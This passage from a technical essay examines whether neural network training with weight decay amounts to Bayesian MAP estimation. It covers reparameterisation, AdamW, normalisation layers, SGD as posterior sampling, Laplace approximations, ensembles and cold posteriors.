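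Qiu and colleagues also doubt that the dependence on parameterisation does much practical harm, because nobody changes a network's parameterisation halfway through training, and people developed today's architectures and optimisers with the standard one. That is a fair defence of weight decay as a method, but it doesn't justify calling the result the most probable network, because they also show that a suitable change of scale can make any chosen θ₀ the MAP estimate, regardless of the data. Writing the parameters as (θ − θ₀)³, for example, makes the density infinite at θ₀. On the less contrived scale 1/θ, a standard Gaussian prior on θ has its highest density at θ = ±√2 instead of at zero.

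### Fixing the ruler

The peak stays at the same function when the parameters change if one fixes a measure of volume in parameter space in advance and converts it along with everything else. Jermyn argues for a measure based on how quickly the model's predictions change with θ. For the pass rate, one multiplies the posterior density by $\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}$, which gives $\theta^{4.5}(1-\theta)^{1.5}$ and a peak at 0.75. Following the same rule from odds or log-odds also gives 0.75. Jeffreys' prior is proportional to this measure, and under that prior Jermyn's estimate is always the maximum likelihood estimate.

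Jermyn's measure doesn't carry over to large networks. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, point out that it degenerates when a network has more weights than the data can pin down, because some changes to the weights don't affect the predictions. They allow any valid way of measuring distance between weight settings (a metric), and show that the peak stays the same when the weights are rewritten, as long as the metric is converted along with them. The usual unstated choice of metric is ordinary distance between weight vectors. Two people who start from the same metric will find the same peak, even if one of them rewrites the weights as a length and a direction, as weight normalisation does. But someone still has to choose the metric, because the data and the prior don't determine it.

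### Is the MAP estimate a Bayesian decision?

Many Bayesians object to MAP on grounds of principle. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A Bayesian who must report one value should report the one with the lowest expected loss, where the expectation is over the posterior.
2. The loss says how bad each error would be, so one can state it before seeing the data.
3. For a continuous parameter, no loss of this kind makes the posterior's peak the best report.

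It follows that reporting the peak isn't a Bayesian decision, even though the calculation uses Bayes' rule.

Bardenet (2025), in the blog post *The MAP is not the territory*, adds that a posterior consists of probabilities, and the density is only a way of computing them. Changing the density at a single point changes no probability, but setting the density of the pass rate to 100 at 0.3 would move the MAP estimate to 0.3. Requiring a continuous density wherever one exists rules out this trick but not the change of scale.

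The MAP estimate is uncontroversial when θ has finitely many possible values. Let the loss be 0 for a correct report and 1 for an incorrect one. The expected loss is then one minus the posterior probability of the reported value, so reporting the most probable value minimises it. *Inferences from prior-based loss functions* (2011) proves this, and also proves that the maximum likelihood estimate is the Bayesian decision if the loss for a mistake is instead one divided by the prior probability of the true value.

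The usual MAP estimate is not the most probable weight, even though weights in a computer have finitely many possible values. Floating-point numbers lie closer together near zero, so each small weight stands for a narrower range. The most probable floating-point weight maximises the density times the width of that range, while the usual MAP estimate maximises the density alone.

For a continuous parameter, the 0–1 loss cannot rank estimates because every estimate is wrong with probability 1. Textbooks therefore count an estimate as correct if it lies within a small tolerance of the true value, and let the tolerance shrink to zero. For the Beta(5,2) posterior, the best estimate with a tolerance of 0.1 is 0.787, and it approaches 0.8 as the tolerance shrinks.

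*Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators* (Bassett and Deride, 2016) shows that the MAP estimate need not be the limit of the Bayes estimates that maximize the probability within a shrinking window. Its example is a posterior with a sharp spike of height 1 at θ = 0, so the MAP estimate is 0. The posterior also has infinitely many plateaus near θ = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the nth with height $1 - 2^{-n}$ and width about $2^{-n}$. Every plateau is lower than the spike, but the spike falls away so steeply that a narrow window captures more probability on a plateau. In a window 1/1024 wide, the average density is about 0.979 at the spike and 0.999 on the tenth plateau. Halving the window moves the best estimate to the eleventh plateau, so the estimates go to infinity as the window shrinks and never approach 0.

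Bassett and Deride also show that the argument does hold if, for some height, the region where the density exceeds that height is bounded and has an interior. Every single-peaked posterior meets this condition. So does the posterior of a classifier network with a Gaussian prior on its weights, despite its many peaks, because the likelihood can't exceed 1 and the prior makes the density approach zero far from the origin.

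The main difficulty for networks is therefore the loss, not the counterexample. Under this loss, a report succeeds only if it is almost exactly right, and all other errors are equally bad. With a tolerance of 0.001, the best report of the pass rate is 0.8, which has a 0.5% chance of success. With the same tolerance in log-odds, the best report is 5/7. Pereyra (2019), in *Revisiting maximum-a-posteriori estimation in log-concave models*, also rejects this derivation, on the grounds that the loss is hard to motivate for continuous quantities and that the limit isn't itself a proper Bayesian estimate.

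### A loss that the peak does minimise

Pereyra offers a different loss. Let Φ be minus the logarithm of the posterior density, and suppose that Φ is smooth and strongly convex, so that the posterior has one well-behaved peak. If u is the report and x the true value, the loss is

$$D_\Phi(u, x) = \Phi(u) - \Phi(x) - \nabla\Phi(x)\cdot(u - x)$$

This loss is called a Bregman divergence. It is the gap at u between the curve Φ and its tangent at x, so it is zero when u = x and positive otherwise. The best report u minimizes the loss averaged over the posterior. The term Φ(x) doesn't involve u, so it doesn't affect the choice. The average of ∇Φ(x) is minus the integral of the density's slope, which is zero because the density vanishes at both ends. Only Φ(u) still depends on u, and it is smallest at the posterior's peak. Swapping u and x in the loss makes the posterior mean the best report instead.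 For a Gaussian posterior, the loss is symmetric and the two reports agree.

This result builds on *Maximum-A-Posteriori Estimates in Linear Inverse Problems with Log-concave Priors* (Burger and Lucka, 2014), which has a similar result for linear models with Gaussian noise. The newer result answers the claim that MAP minimises no expected loss. Bardenet objects that the loss is built from the posterior and therefore depends on the data.

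For the pass rate, the loss works out as

$$D(u, x) = 4\left[\frac{u}{x} - 1 - \ln\frac{u}{x}\right] + \left[\frac{1-u}{1-x} - 1 - \ln\frac{1-u}{1-x}\right]$$

The 4 is the three passes plus one from the prior. If the system had passed ten tests instead of three, the 4 would be 11, and the same error about the same true pass rate would get a larger loss. But the harm an error does shouldn't depend on how many tests came before it. Bardenet notes that letting the loss depend on the data breaks the most common axioms of Bayesian decision theory, which makes it hard to read the posterior as a degree of belief. He doesn't treat this as fatal, and says he has become more relaxed about what counts as Bayesian.

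Pereyra anticipated the objection. He thinks choosing how to summarise a posterior is an unusual decision, which one may reasonably make after seeing the posterior. He adds that the loss doesn't depend on the data in linear models with Gaussian noise, which cover much of image restoration, the field he writes for. The MAP estimate can do well there. In one of his denoising experiments, it raised an image's signal-to-noise ratio from 17.6 to 19.8 decibels, while the posterior mean raised it only to 17.7.

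Neither defence applies to neural networks. Swapping two different hidden units gives a second, equally high peak at different weights, and a posterior with two peaks can't satisfy Pereyra's condition. Even where the condition holds, the loss depends on the scale used for the parameter. Repeating the calculation in log-odds gives a different loss, and the estimate that minimises its expected value is 5/7.

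### When the formula belongs to another model

As noted in the previous section, a penalty alone doesn't identify a prior. The test example has the same ambiguity. After k passes in n tests, the MAP estimate under the Beta(2,2) prior and the posterior mean under the uniform prior are both (k+1)/(n+2).

Gribonval and Nikolova (2018), in *On Bayesian estimation and proximity operators*, prove that this ambiguity is widespread in denoising, where one estimates an unknown x from a noisy measurement y. If the noise is Gaussian, with the same variance in every direction, then for any prior on x there is a penalty $\tilde\varphi$ such that

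$$E[x \mid y] = \arg\min_x \left\{ \tfrac{1}{2}\|y - x\|^2 + \tilde\varphi(x) \right\}$$

The right-hand side has the same form as MAP estimation with Gaussian noise, yet it computes a posterior mean. Unless the prior is Gaussian, the penalty differs from the one MAP would derive from that prior. The result also covers some non-Gaussian noise, including Poisson-distributed counts, so using squared error in such a formula doesn't imply a belief that the noise is Gaussian.

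Suppose x is either −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the noise has variance 1. If we measure y = 1, the posterior mean is tanh(1), about 0.76. The formula above has its minimum at 0.76, so anyone who reads it as MAP will conclude that 0.76 is a probable value of x, even though the actual prior gives it probability zero.

The penalty can also depend on the noise. Liu (2026), in *Can one regularizer reproduce posterior means at two noise levels?*, proves that if x must lie in a bounded region and isn't known in advance, no single penalty reproduces the posterior mean at two different noise levels. A prior on x doesn't depend on the noise, so a penalty that does can't be the negative logarithm of a prior. The practical effect may be small. In Liu's example, where x is either −1 or 1, using the penalty for noise variance 2 when the variance is 3 adds only 0.0026 to the mean squared error.

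Gribonval and Nikolova consider it a mistake to infer a belief in a prior from the choice of penalty. People use the absolute-value penalty because it produces zeros, whether or not they believe in the Laplace prior that leads to it under MAP. That belief would often be wrong anyway, since a long list of independent draws from a Laplace distribution is, with high probability, not close to any list that is mostly zeros. Even when the unknowns do follow a Laplace distribution, MAP estimation with this correct prior does worse than a plain squared penalty if there are few measurements and little noise.

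These theorems are about recovering a signal from noisy measurements, and nobody has proved a counterpart for the weights of a deep network. Gribonval and Nikolova also don't conclude that the posterior mean is always better. If the data determine an angle only up to whole turns, the posterior has many equally good peaks, and the mean falls between them at an angle that may not fit the data. Network weights have the same problem, since averaging two solutions that differ only in the order of their hidden units can give a network that computes a different function.

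## Whether ordinary training computes either estimate

Without a penalty, the likelihood may have no maximum at finite weights for training to reach. Weight decay can give training a definite target, the peak of a posterior. Training with weight decay is MAP estimation only if the decay step is the gradient of a log prior, the posterior has a peak, and training reaches it.

### Two places to put the decay

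For plain gradient descent with learning rate η, one step on the penalised loss $f(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta(\nabla f + \lambda\theta) = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta - \eta\nabla f$$

so shrinking the weights and penalising them are the same operation. Adam's rescaling of each weight's step complicates this. Let m and v be running averages of g and g², where g is the gradient that the optimiser receives. The decay can go in either of two places:

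$$\text{Adam with an L2 penalty:}\quad g = \nabla f + \lambda\theta, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon}$$

$$\text{AdamW:}\quad g = \nabla f, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon} - \eta\lambda\theta$$

Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, introduced AdamW and proved that no choice of penalty coefficient makes Adam with an L2 penalty equivalent to it. Adam divides the whole gradient, including the penalty's contribution, by √v, where v is a running average of the squared gradient, so the penalty shrinks weights with large gradients less. AdamW shrinks every weight by the same proportion.

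Adam with an L2 penalty stops moving, on average, where the gradient of the penalised loss is zero, which is the condition for a MAP estimate. AdamW stops where

$$\nabla f = -\lambda\sqrt{v}\,\theta$$

If this were a MAP estimate, the right-hand side would be the gradient of a log prior. But v comes from the gradients of the loss, so it depends on the data. Loshchilov and Hutter show that if v never changed, AdamW would minimise a loss with the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j \sqrt{v_j}\,\theta_j^2$. This penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior that is narrower for weights with larger gradients, but in practice v changes at every step.

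A single weight w with loss $\frac{1}{2}(w-3)^2$ and λ = 0.1 shows the difference. Each mini-batch gives the gradient plus random noise, and the learning rate is small.

| Standard deviation of the gradient noise | Adam with L2 settles near | AdamW settles near |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.73 | 2.97 |
| 1 | 2.73 | 2.72 |
| 10 | 2.73 | 1.49 |

Using 100 times as many examples per batch cuts the gradient noise by a factor of ten, so a prior inferred from the weights AdamW finds would have to depend on the batch size.

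Most practitioners abandoned Adam with an L2 penalty, the version that does aim at the MAP estimate. In Loshchilov and Hutter's image experiments, AdamW's test error was 15% lower in relative terms than that of Adam with an L2 penalty, and Adam with its best L2 penalty did about as well as Adam with none.

Muon also applies the decay separately. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, proves that on a simple quadratic loss a constant decay λ eventually confines every singular value of Muon's weight matrix to at most 1/λ, so training can never reach a minimum that requires larger ones. Apte instead multiplies the decay by the current learning rate as a fraction of its peak. The decay then shrinks faster than the gradient steps do, and under standard conditions training approaches a stationary point of the *unpenalised* loss, which depends on the likelihood alone. In a model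 with 932 million parameters, this version took 264,000 steps to match the best validation loss that ordinary Muon reached in 374,000.

### A Bayesian model that does give AdamW

*Bayesian filtering unifies adaptive and non-adaptive neural network optimization methods* (Aitchison, 2018) derives AdamW's decay by applying Bayes' rule to a different unknown, the best value of one weight given the current values of all the others. This value, $w^*$, keeps moving as training adjusts the other weights. Aitchison treats each mini-batch gradient as a noisy measurement of how far the weight is from $w^*$. Estimating a moving quantity from noisy measurements is called filtering, and the classic method, the Kalman filter, alternates between predicting where the quantity has moved and correcting the prediction with the next measurement.

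The prediction needs a model of the movement, and Aitchison uses

$$w^*_{t+1} \sim N\!\left(\left(1 - \frac{\eta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) w^*_t,\; \eta^2\right)$$

The factor in front of $w^*_t$ keeps the variance of the value at σ², whereas without it the value would wander ever further from zero. Because of this factor, the prediction step multiplies the weight by a number slightly below one before the correction step uses the gradient, so the decay is not divided by √v. With η and σ² both equal to 0.001, which Aitchison considers realistic, that number is 0.9995 per step. The correction step multiplies the gradient by the filter's current variance for that weight, which approaches Adam's step size when gradients are large.

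Loshchilov and Hutter cite Aitchison's theory as a justification for AdamW. The theory does not make the trained weights a MAP estimate of θ, because its prior describes how a weight's best value drifts during training, and the drift depends on the learning rate. It also treats the weights as independent and replaces the real movement of the other weights with random drift. To match practice, Aitchison replaces the derived factor η²/2σ² with a free parameter λ, so the theory explains why the decay is separate from the gradient update but not how strong it is.

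### What decay does in large models

If AdamW's updates are roughly independent of the current weights, the size of the weights follows from a short calculation, which Chou (2025) gives in *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay*. Each step multiplies a weight by (1 − ηλ) and adds a random change. If that change has a typical size of η, the variance V of the weight settles where

$$V = (1-\eta\lambda)^2 V + \eta^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V \approx \frac{\eta}{2\lambda}$$

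With a learning rate of η = 0.0003 and weight decay of λ = 0.1, a typical weight is about 0.04. Doubling the learning rate makes the weights about 1.4 times larger, although neither the data nor any prior has changed. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same dependence on $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$ in language models, regardless of the initial weights.

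With λ = 0.1 and ten trillion training tokens, the formula $s^2 = 1/(N\lambda)$ gives an absurdly narrow implied prior. Its standard deviation would be one millionth, so a typical weight would be about 40,000 standard deviations from zero.

The way the best weight decay λ changes with dataset size and network width is consistent with a prior, but also with another explanation. Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, found that the best λ falls in proportion to 1/N as the dataset grows, which keeps the implied Gaussian prior fixed. They also found that the best λ rises with the width of the network, as a prior would predict if its variance shrank with width, as the variance of initial weights usually does. Their explanation is that AdamW's weights are a moving average of recent updates over about 1/(ηλ) steps, or 10,000 steps for a learning rate η of 0.001 and λ =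 0.1. The best window covers a roughly constant number of passes over the data, so a larger dataset needs a smaller λ. A wider network usually has a lower learning rate, so it needs a larger λ to keep the same window.

A more direct test is to remove the decay and see whether something other than a prior can replace it. Decay keeps the weights small, which makes each step larger relative to them and so raises the effective learning rate η/‖w‖, the ratio of the learning rate to the norm of the weights. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters without decay, but adjusted the learning rate so that this ratio matched that of runs with decay. The loss curves matched throughout when they used 32-bit numbers, but in a lower-precision format the runs without decay diverged.

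Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, measured more precisely how closely a learning-rate schedule can match the effect of weight decay. After they removed a decay of 0.1 and adapted the learning rate, the loss differed from the original run's by 0.0048 on average, less than the 0.011 to 0.016 difference from changing only the random seed in their reference setup. A prior changes which weights are best, whereas a learning-rate schedule changes only how training moves the weights. Because the schedule reproduces almost the whole effect on the loss, decay in this setting doesn't noticeably act as a prior.

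These results are about models that see most of their data once. When data repeat, weight decay can reduce overfitting. According to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), ordinary language models with a billion parameters converged faster without decay in one pass over 96 billion tokens, but removing decay made validation loss much worse in 96 passes over one billion tokens. Decay may also have benefits that don't show up in training loss. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that models pretrained with more decay gained more from later fine-tuning.

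### A posterior without a peak

Plain gradient descent with weight decay follows the gradient of a Gaussian log prior, but even then there may be no MAP estimate. Most modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through them to a standard size. Doubling all the weights that feed such a layer leaves the network's output unchanged, because the layer cancels the doubling. Shrinking those weights likewise leaves the likelihood unchanged but raises the prior density, so the posterior density can keep rising as they approach zero without ever reaching a maximum.

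Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning*, call a network normalised if it has a group of weights θ″ that one can multiply by any k > 0 without changing the output. They prove that the log loss of such a network plus a squared penalty has no local minimum. The proof is short:

1. Multiplying θ″ by k leaves the log loss unchanged.
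2. The penalty gets smaller as k gets smaller.
3. So from any setting of the weights, shrinking θ″ slightly lowers the total, and there is no smallest positive k at which to stop.

A MAP estimate would have to be a minimum of this total, so no MAP estimate exists.

Suppose a network has two weights and only their direction affects its output. In the best direction the log loss is 0.3, and the penalty is 0.05 times the squared length of the weight vector. The total is 0.5 at length 2, 0.35 at length 1 and 0.3005 at length 0.1. Shrinking the weights further brings the total as close to 0.3 as one likes, but it never reaches 0.3, because at length zero the weights have no direction and the network's output is undefined.

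The posterior still exists. Under a Gaussian prior that treats all directions alike, the length and direction of the weights are independent, and the data are informative only about the direction. The posterior over directions, and so every prediction averaged over it, is therefore the same whether the prior's standard deviation is 0.01 or 100. If we measure density by angle instead, the most probable direction is the maximum likelihood one. The penalty that is supposed to turn maximum likelihood into MAP thus changes neither the averaged predictions nor the most probable direction.

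Real training doesn't shrink these weights to zero. The loss is constant along each ray from the origin, so the gradient is perpendicular to the weights, and every gradient step makes them slightly longer. Weight decay shortens them, and the two effects balance at a length that depends on the learning rate. In plain gradient descent, this length is proportional to $(\eta/\lambda)^{1/4}$ if the typical size of the gradient at a given length stays constant, so dividing the learning rate by 16 halves the length.

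The proof needs only one scale-invariant group of weights. Many transformers, the networks behind language models, have one, although Liu and colleagues point out that transformers are not scale-invariant as a whole. In these transformers, each block adds its output to a running sum, and a normalisation layer precedes every block and the final layer. Doubling the token embeddings and each block's output weights doubles the whole sum, and the normalisation layers cancel the doubling, unless the final layer reuses the embeddings. In practice, normalisation layers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This constant can create a minimum, but its position depends on the constant.

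This matters for methods that estimate uncertainty by fitting a Gaussian around the posterior's peak. Antorán and colleagues add that people almost never train networks to convergence. As a remedy, they approximate the network with a model that is linear in its weights, which has a proper minimum, and give each normalised group of weights its own prior.

### Longer runs need less decay

Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *Understanding and Scheduling Weight Decay*, trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with many values of the weight decay λ. When every run lasted 200 epochs, the best value was about 0.0005. They then trained each network for 0.1/λ epochs, so a run with half the decay lasted twice as long. Test error kept falling as λ fell, and the best value tended to zero.

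Xie and colleagues argue that a prior can't behave like this, because prior knowledge about the weights can't depend on how long a computer runs.

They also offer another explanation of decay. Let $\theta^*$ be the minimum of the loss in one direction and H the curvature there, which is large if the loss rises steeply. Under gradient descent with decay, the weight moves towards

$$\frac{H}{H+\lambda}\,\theta^* \qquad \text{over roughly} \qquad \frac{1}{\eta(H+\lambda)} \text{ steps}$$

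With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, a weight in a steep direction with H = 1 approaches 99.95% of $\theta^*$ with a time constant of about 10 steps, so decay hardly matters. In a flat direction with H = 0.0001, decay shortens the time constant from 100,000 steps to about 17,000, but the weight approaches only a sixth of $\theta^*$. Most directions in a deep network are nearly flat. Decay therefore speeds up training but leaves the weights further from $\theta^*$, and the speed matters less to someone who can train for longer.

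Loshchilov and Hutter also found that longer runs need less weight decay, and suggested scaling it by one over the square root of the number of epochs. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), a decay of 0.5 mostly beat 0.1, except in the longest runs, which used 16.8 billion tokens.

The MAP estimate for a given λ, if it exists, does not depend on the length of training. But if the best λ depends on the length of the run, then researchers who tune λ are compensating for runs that stop before reaching the estimate, so their training does not compute it.

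Networks that reach the same value of the objective can also differ in test error. D'Angelo and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with one value of λ and several initial learning rates, then lowered the learning rate in every run. The runs ended with the same training loss and the same weight norm, and therefore the same penalised loss. If that loss were a negative log posterior, their final weights would have equal posterior density. But the runs that started with a large learning rate had the lowest test error.

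### Training as a random draw

The starting weights and the order of the mini-batches are random, so training the same network repeatedly gives a distribution of results. Some researchers think this distribution is close to a posterior. On that view, a trained network is more like a random draw from the posterior than like the MAP estimate, which is the posterior's peak. Suppose 10% of the posterior probability is in a narrow region of weights where the density is 10, and 90% is in a broad region where the density is 1. The MAP estimate is in the narrow region, but a random draw has a 90% chance of being in the broad one.

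*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains that gradient descent with the right amount of added random noise samples from the posterior if it runs long enough. Its chance of ending in a given minimum is then proportional to the posterior probability around that minimum. But the noise in ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which comes from mini-batches, differs in strength between directions in parameter space, so the theory doesn't guarantee the same result.

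Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the two distributions directly. In their main experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers on 10,000 images to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. They defined the network's "function" as its labels on 100 test images, so there are about $10^{30}$ possible functions.

They trained the network a million times from random starting weights, stopping each run when the network got every training label right, and counted how often each function appeared. The posterior is the distribution of functions that random initial weights produce, conditioned on the training data. Sampling it directly is infeasible, so they instead drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, a simpler model that matches the network exactly in the limit of infinitely wide layers.

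The two sets of samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior samples. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each set. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The probabilities also correlated strongly for other optimisers, for convolutional networks on images of clothing, and for a network that classified film reviews.

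Mingard and colleagues explain this by the volume of weight space that each function occupies, which can vary by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Training from a random start is far more likely to reach a function that occupies a huge volume. If this explanation is right, the preference for functions that generalise comes mostly from the architecture, with little contribution from SGD.

One objection is that Mingard and colleagues compared their trained networks with the posterior of an infinitely wide network, not the posterior of the network they trained. For cross-entropy training they needed a second approximation, and the agreement was looser. They mention that Wenzel and colleagues found larger differences in 2020 by sampling the posteriors of finite networks. The tests were also small, with two classes and at most 100 test inputs, because doubling the test set roughly squares the number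 of runs required.

The posterior also leaves out training choices that affect the result. With Adam and cross-entropy, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the average test error from 1.13% to 2.67%, although the batch size doesn't appear in Bayes' rule. Mingard and colleagues call this a second-order effect. Although the error more than doubled, that description is reasonable if the question is why networks generalise at all.

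The agreement also got much worse with 20% of the training labels randomised. The functions common to both samples still accounted for 99.3% of the posterior probability, but only 24.3% of the optimiser's. Average test error was 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.8% for the Gaussian process. The heuristic about volumes predicts this, because with noisy labels no small set of functions dominates. But real datasets contain wrong labels, and most tasks are harder than telling odd digits from even ones, so the agreement may often be weaker in practice.

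The prior here is the distribution of the initial weights, which engineers choose to keep signals at a stable size as they pass through the layers, not to express a belief about θ. Mingard and colleagues respond that any reasonable choice gives nearly the same distribution over functions, at least for ReLU networks. They also define the posterior with a likelihood of 1 for a function that matches every training label and 0 for any other. Even if SGD does sample from this posterior, it differs from the one that log loss and weight decay define.

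Their definition of a function also ignores confidence, so two networks count as agreeing on an image if one gives it a probability of 0.51 of being odd and the other gives it 0.99. The experiments are therefore evidence about which labels trained networks give, but not about whether the networks' probabilities resemble the posterior predictive distribution.

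## Averaging over parameters instead of choosing one

Suppose that after training only two settings of a network's weights remain plausible. Setting A has a posterior probability of 0.6 and gives some event a probability of 0.9. Setting B has a posterior probability of 0.4 and gives the event 0.2. MAP estimation picks A and predicts 0.9. The posterior predictive distribution averages the two:

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.62$$

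If the posterior is right, events like this happen 62% of the time. A forecast of 0.9 then has an expected log loss of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for a forecast of 0.62.

The average alone also leaves something out. If A and B both predicted 0.62, the average would be the same, but more data would not change it. When they predict 0.9 and 0.2, data that settle which one is right will move the forecast a long way. Duffield, Donatella and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors*, separate the two cases using entropy, the lowest expected log loss that a distribution allows:

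$$\underbrace{\text{entropy of the average}}_{0.664} = \underbrace{\text{average of the entropies}}_{0.395} + \underbrace{\text{disagreement}}_{0.269}$$

The middle term, often called aleatoric uncertainty, is the uncertainty that would remain if one knew which setting was right. The last term is the epistemic uncertainty about θ, and it is zero when A and B agree. Someone who has only setting A can compute its entropy, 0.325, but cannot determine the epistemic uncertainty from it.

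A real network has far too many plausible settings to list, so every practical method replaces the posterior with something simpler.

### A Gaussian around the trained weights

*Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) describes the Laplace approximation, which starts from a trained network. Let $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ be the summed log loss plus the penalty. This sum equals the negative log posterior up to a constant.

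1. Train the network to a minimum of $\mathcal{L}$, the MAP estimate.
2. Compute the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of $\mathcal{L}$ at that point. The slope there is zero, so nearby

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) \approx \mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{MAP}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_{\text{MAP}})^\top H\, (\theta - \theta_{\text{MAP}})$$

   which is the formula for a Gaussian with mean $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$ and covariance $H^{-1}$. Where the loss curves steeply, the data pin the weights down and the Gaussian is narrow.
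3. Draw weights from this Gaussian and average their predictions.

The one-weight classifier with two agreeing examples is a good test because its exact posterior is easy to compute. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the MAP estimate is w ≈ 0.67 and the second derivative there is about 1.45, so the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.83. Averaging hardly matters at x = 1, where one of the training examples lies. The plug-in probability of the label +1 is 0.66, the Laplace average is 0.64 and the exact average is 0.65. At x = 10, far from both examples, the plug-in probability is 0.999, while the Laplace and exact averages are both 0.79. The averages are lower because there is still about a one-in-five chance that w is negative, which would reverse the prediction. The plug-in forecast ignores that chance and becomes more confident the further x is from the data.

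Step 2 is difficult in a large network. A million weights give a Hessian with a trillion entries, and inverting it is harder still. One can keep only the diagonal, approximate each layer's block by a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, or apply the method only to the last layer and hold the other weights at their trained values. The last-layer option is the default in the software that Daxberger and colleagues released. The Hessian can also have negative curvature in some directions, so most implementations replace it with a related matrix that can't have negative curvature.

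The method also assumes there is a peak, and the previous section showed that networks with normalisation layers may not have one. *laplax* (2025), a paper describing a newer software package, notes that exact MAP estimates are hard to obtain in deep learning. The package can use the linear approximation that Antorán and colleagues used, which gives a valid covariance at any weights if the penalty is strictly convex. Even a Gaussian that fits well describes only one region of weight space, so if A and B are in separate regions, a Gaussian around A contains no information about B.

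### Ensembles and samplers

A deep ensemble can cover both regions. It averages the predictions of several networks with the same architecture, each trained from different random starting weights. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) introduced the method as an alternative to Bayesian methods for estimating uncertainty.

An ensemble weights each setting by how often training reaches it, which may not match its posterior probability. If 70% of training runs ended at B, a large ensemble would predict 0.41 instead of 0.62. Within each region, the ensemble also includes only the points where training stopped and leaves out the settings around them.

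Posterior sampling tries to get the weights right. The simplest version, Langevin dynamics, is the noisy gradient descent that the previous section described:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\eta}{N}\nabla \log p(\theta \mid D) + \sqrt{\frac{2\eta}{N}}\;\xi$$

where N is the number of training examples, η the learning rate and ξ a fresh draw of standard Gaussian noise. The steps have to be small and the chain of weights long. Without the noise, it is ordinary gradient descent on the penalised loss. Duffield and colleagues therefore suggest turning an ensemble into a posterior sample by adding the noise to each member's training.

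They also observe that the noise is tiny when N is large, so an ordinary ensemble already approximates the posterior in some sense. That is true in the directions that the data constrain. But if a weight never affects the predictions on the training set, its posterior is just its prior, and the noise has to spread it that far. With 50,000 examples, a learning rate of 0.1 and a prior standard deviation of 1, this takes on the order of 500,000 steps, or about 1,300 passes over the data in batches of 128. Ordinary training stops long before that and has no noise of the right size. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, count ensembles as a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases.

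Mini-batch gradients and finite step sizes both introduce errors. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) avoids these errors but requires a great deal of computation. It treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over the surface $\mathcal{L}$, gives the particle a random push, and follows its path using gradients from the whole dataset. It then accepts or rejects the endpoint by a rule that corrects for the finite steps.

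### The sharpened-posterior debate

Better samplers let researchers ask whether the posterior that people write down, with its Gaussian prior and its log loss, makes good predictions at all. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, reported that it doesn't. They sampled from

$$p_T(\theta \mid D) \propto \big(p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)\big)^{1/T}$$

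where T is called the temperature. At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. A T below 1 sharpens it, as though the dataset contained 1/T copies of every example and the prior were narrower too, and as T approaches zero only the peak remains.

Setting T = 0.1 changes the posterior from Beta(5,2) to Beta(41,11) for the system that passed all three tests. The predicted pass rate rises from 0.71 to 0.79, close to the MAP estimate of 0.8. The probability that the true rate is below one half falls from 11% to less than one in 100,000, which is more certainty than three tests can justify.

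Yet sharpening improved predictions in experiments by Wenzel and colleagues. They used ResNet-20, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, and a smaller network that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. On both tasks, averaging over the posterior at T = 1 gave worse predictions than a single network trained by SGD. On CIFAR-10, accuracy and log loss improved greatly once T was below 0.1, and even at T = 0.0001 the average predicted better than the single network. They searched the literature and found no deep network that did well at T = 1. In some earlier papers, coding mistakes had accidentally sharpened the posterior.

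They then looked for the cause. They tested their mini-batch sampler on synthetic data drawn from the prior and the model, where T = 1 must be best on average. The sampler agreed with HMC and T = 1 was best, so they thought the sampler was unlikely to be the cause. Changing the batch size made no real difference. They suspected the prior because a ResNet-20 with weights drawn from it tended to favour the same few classes for every image. But changing the prior's width did not remove the effect, and they left the question open.

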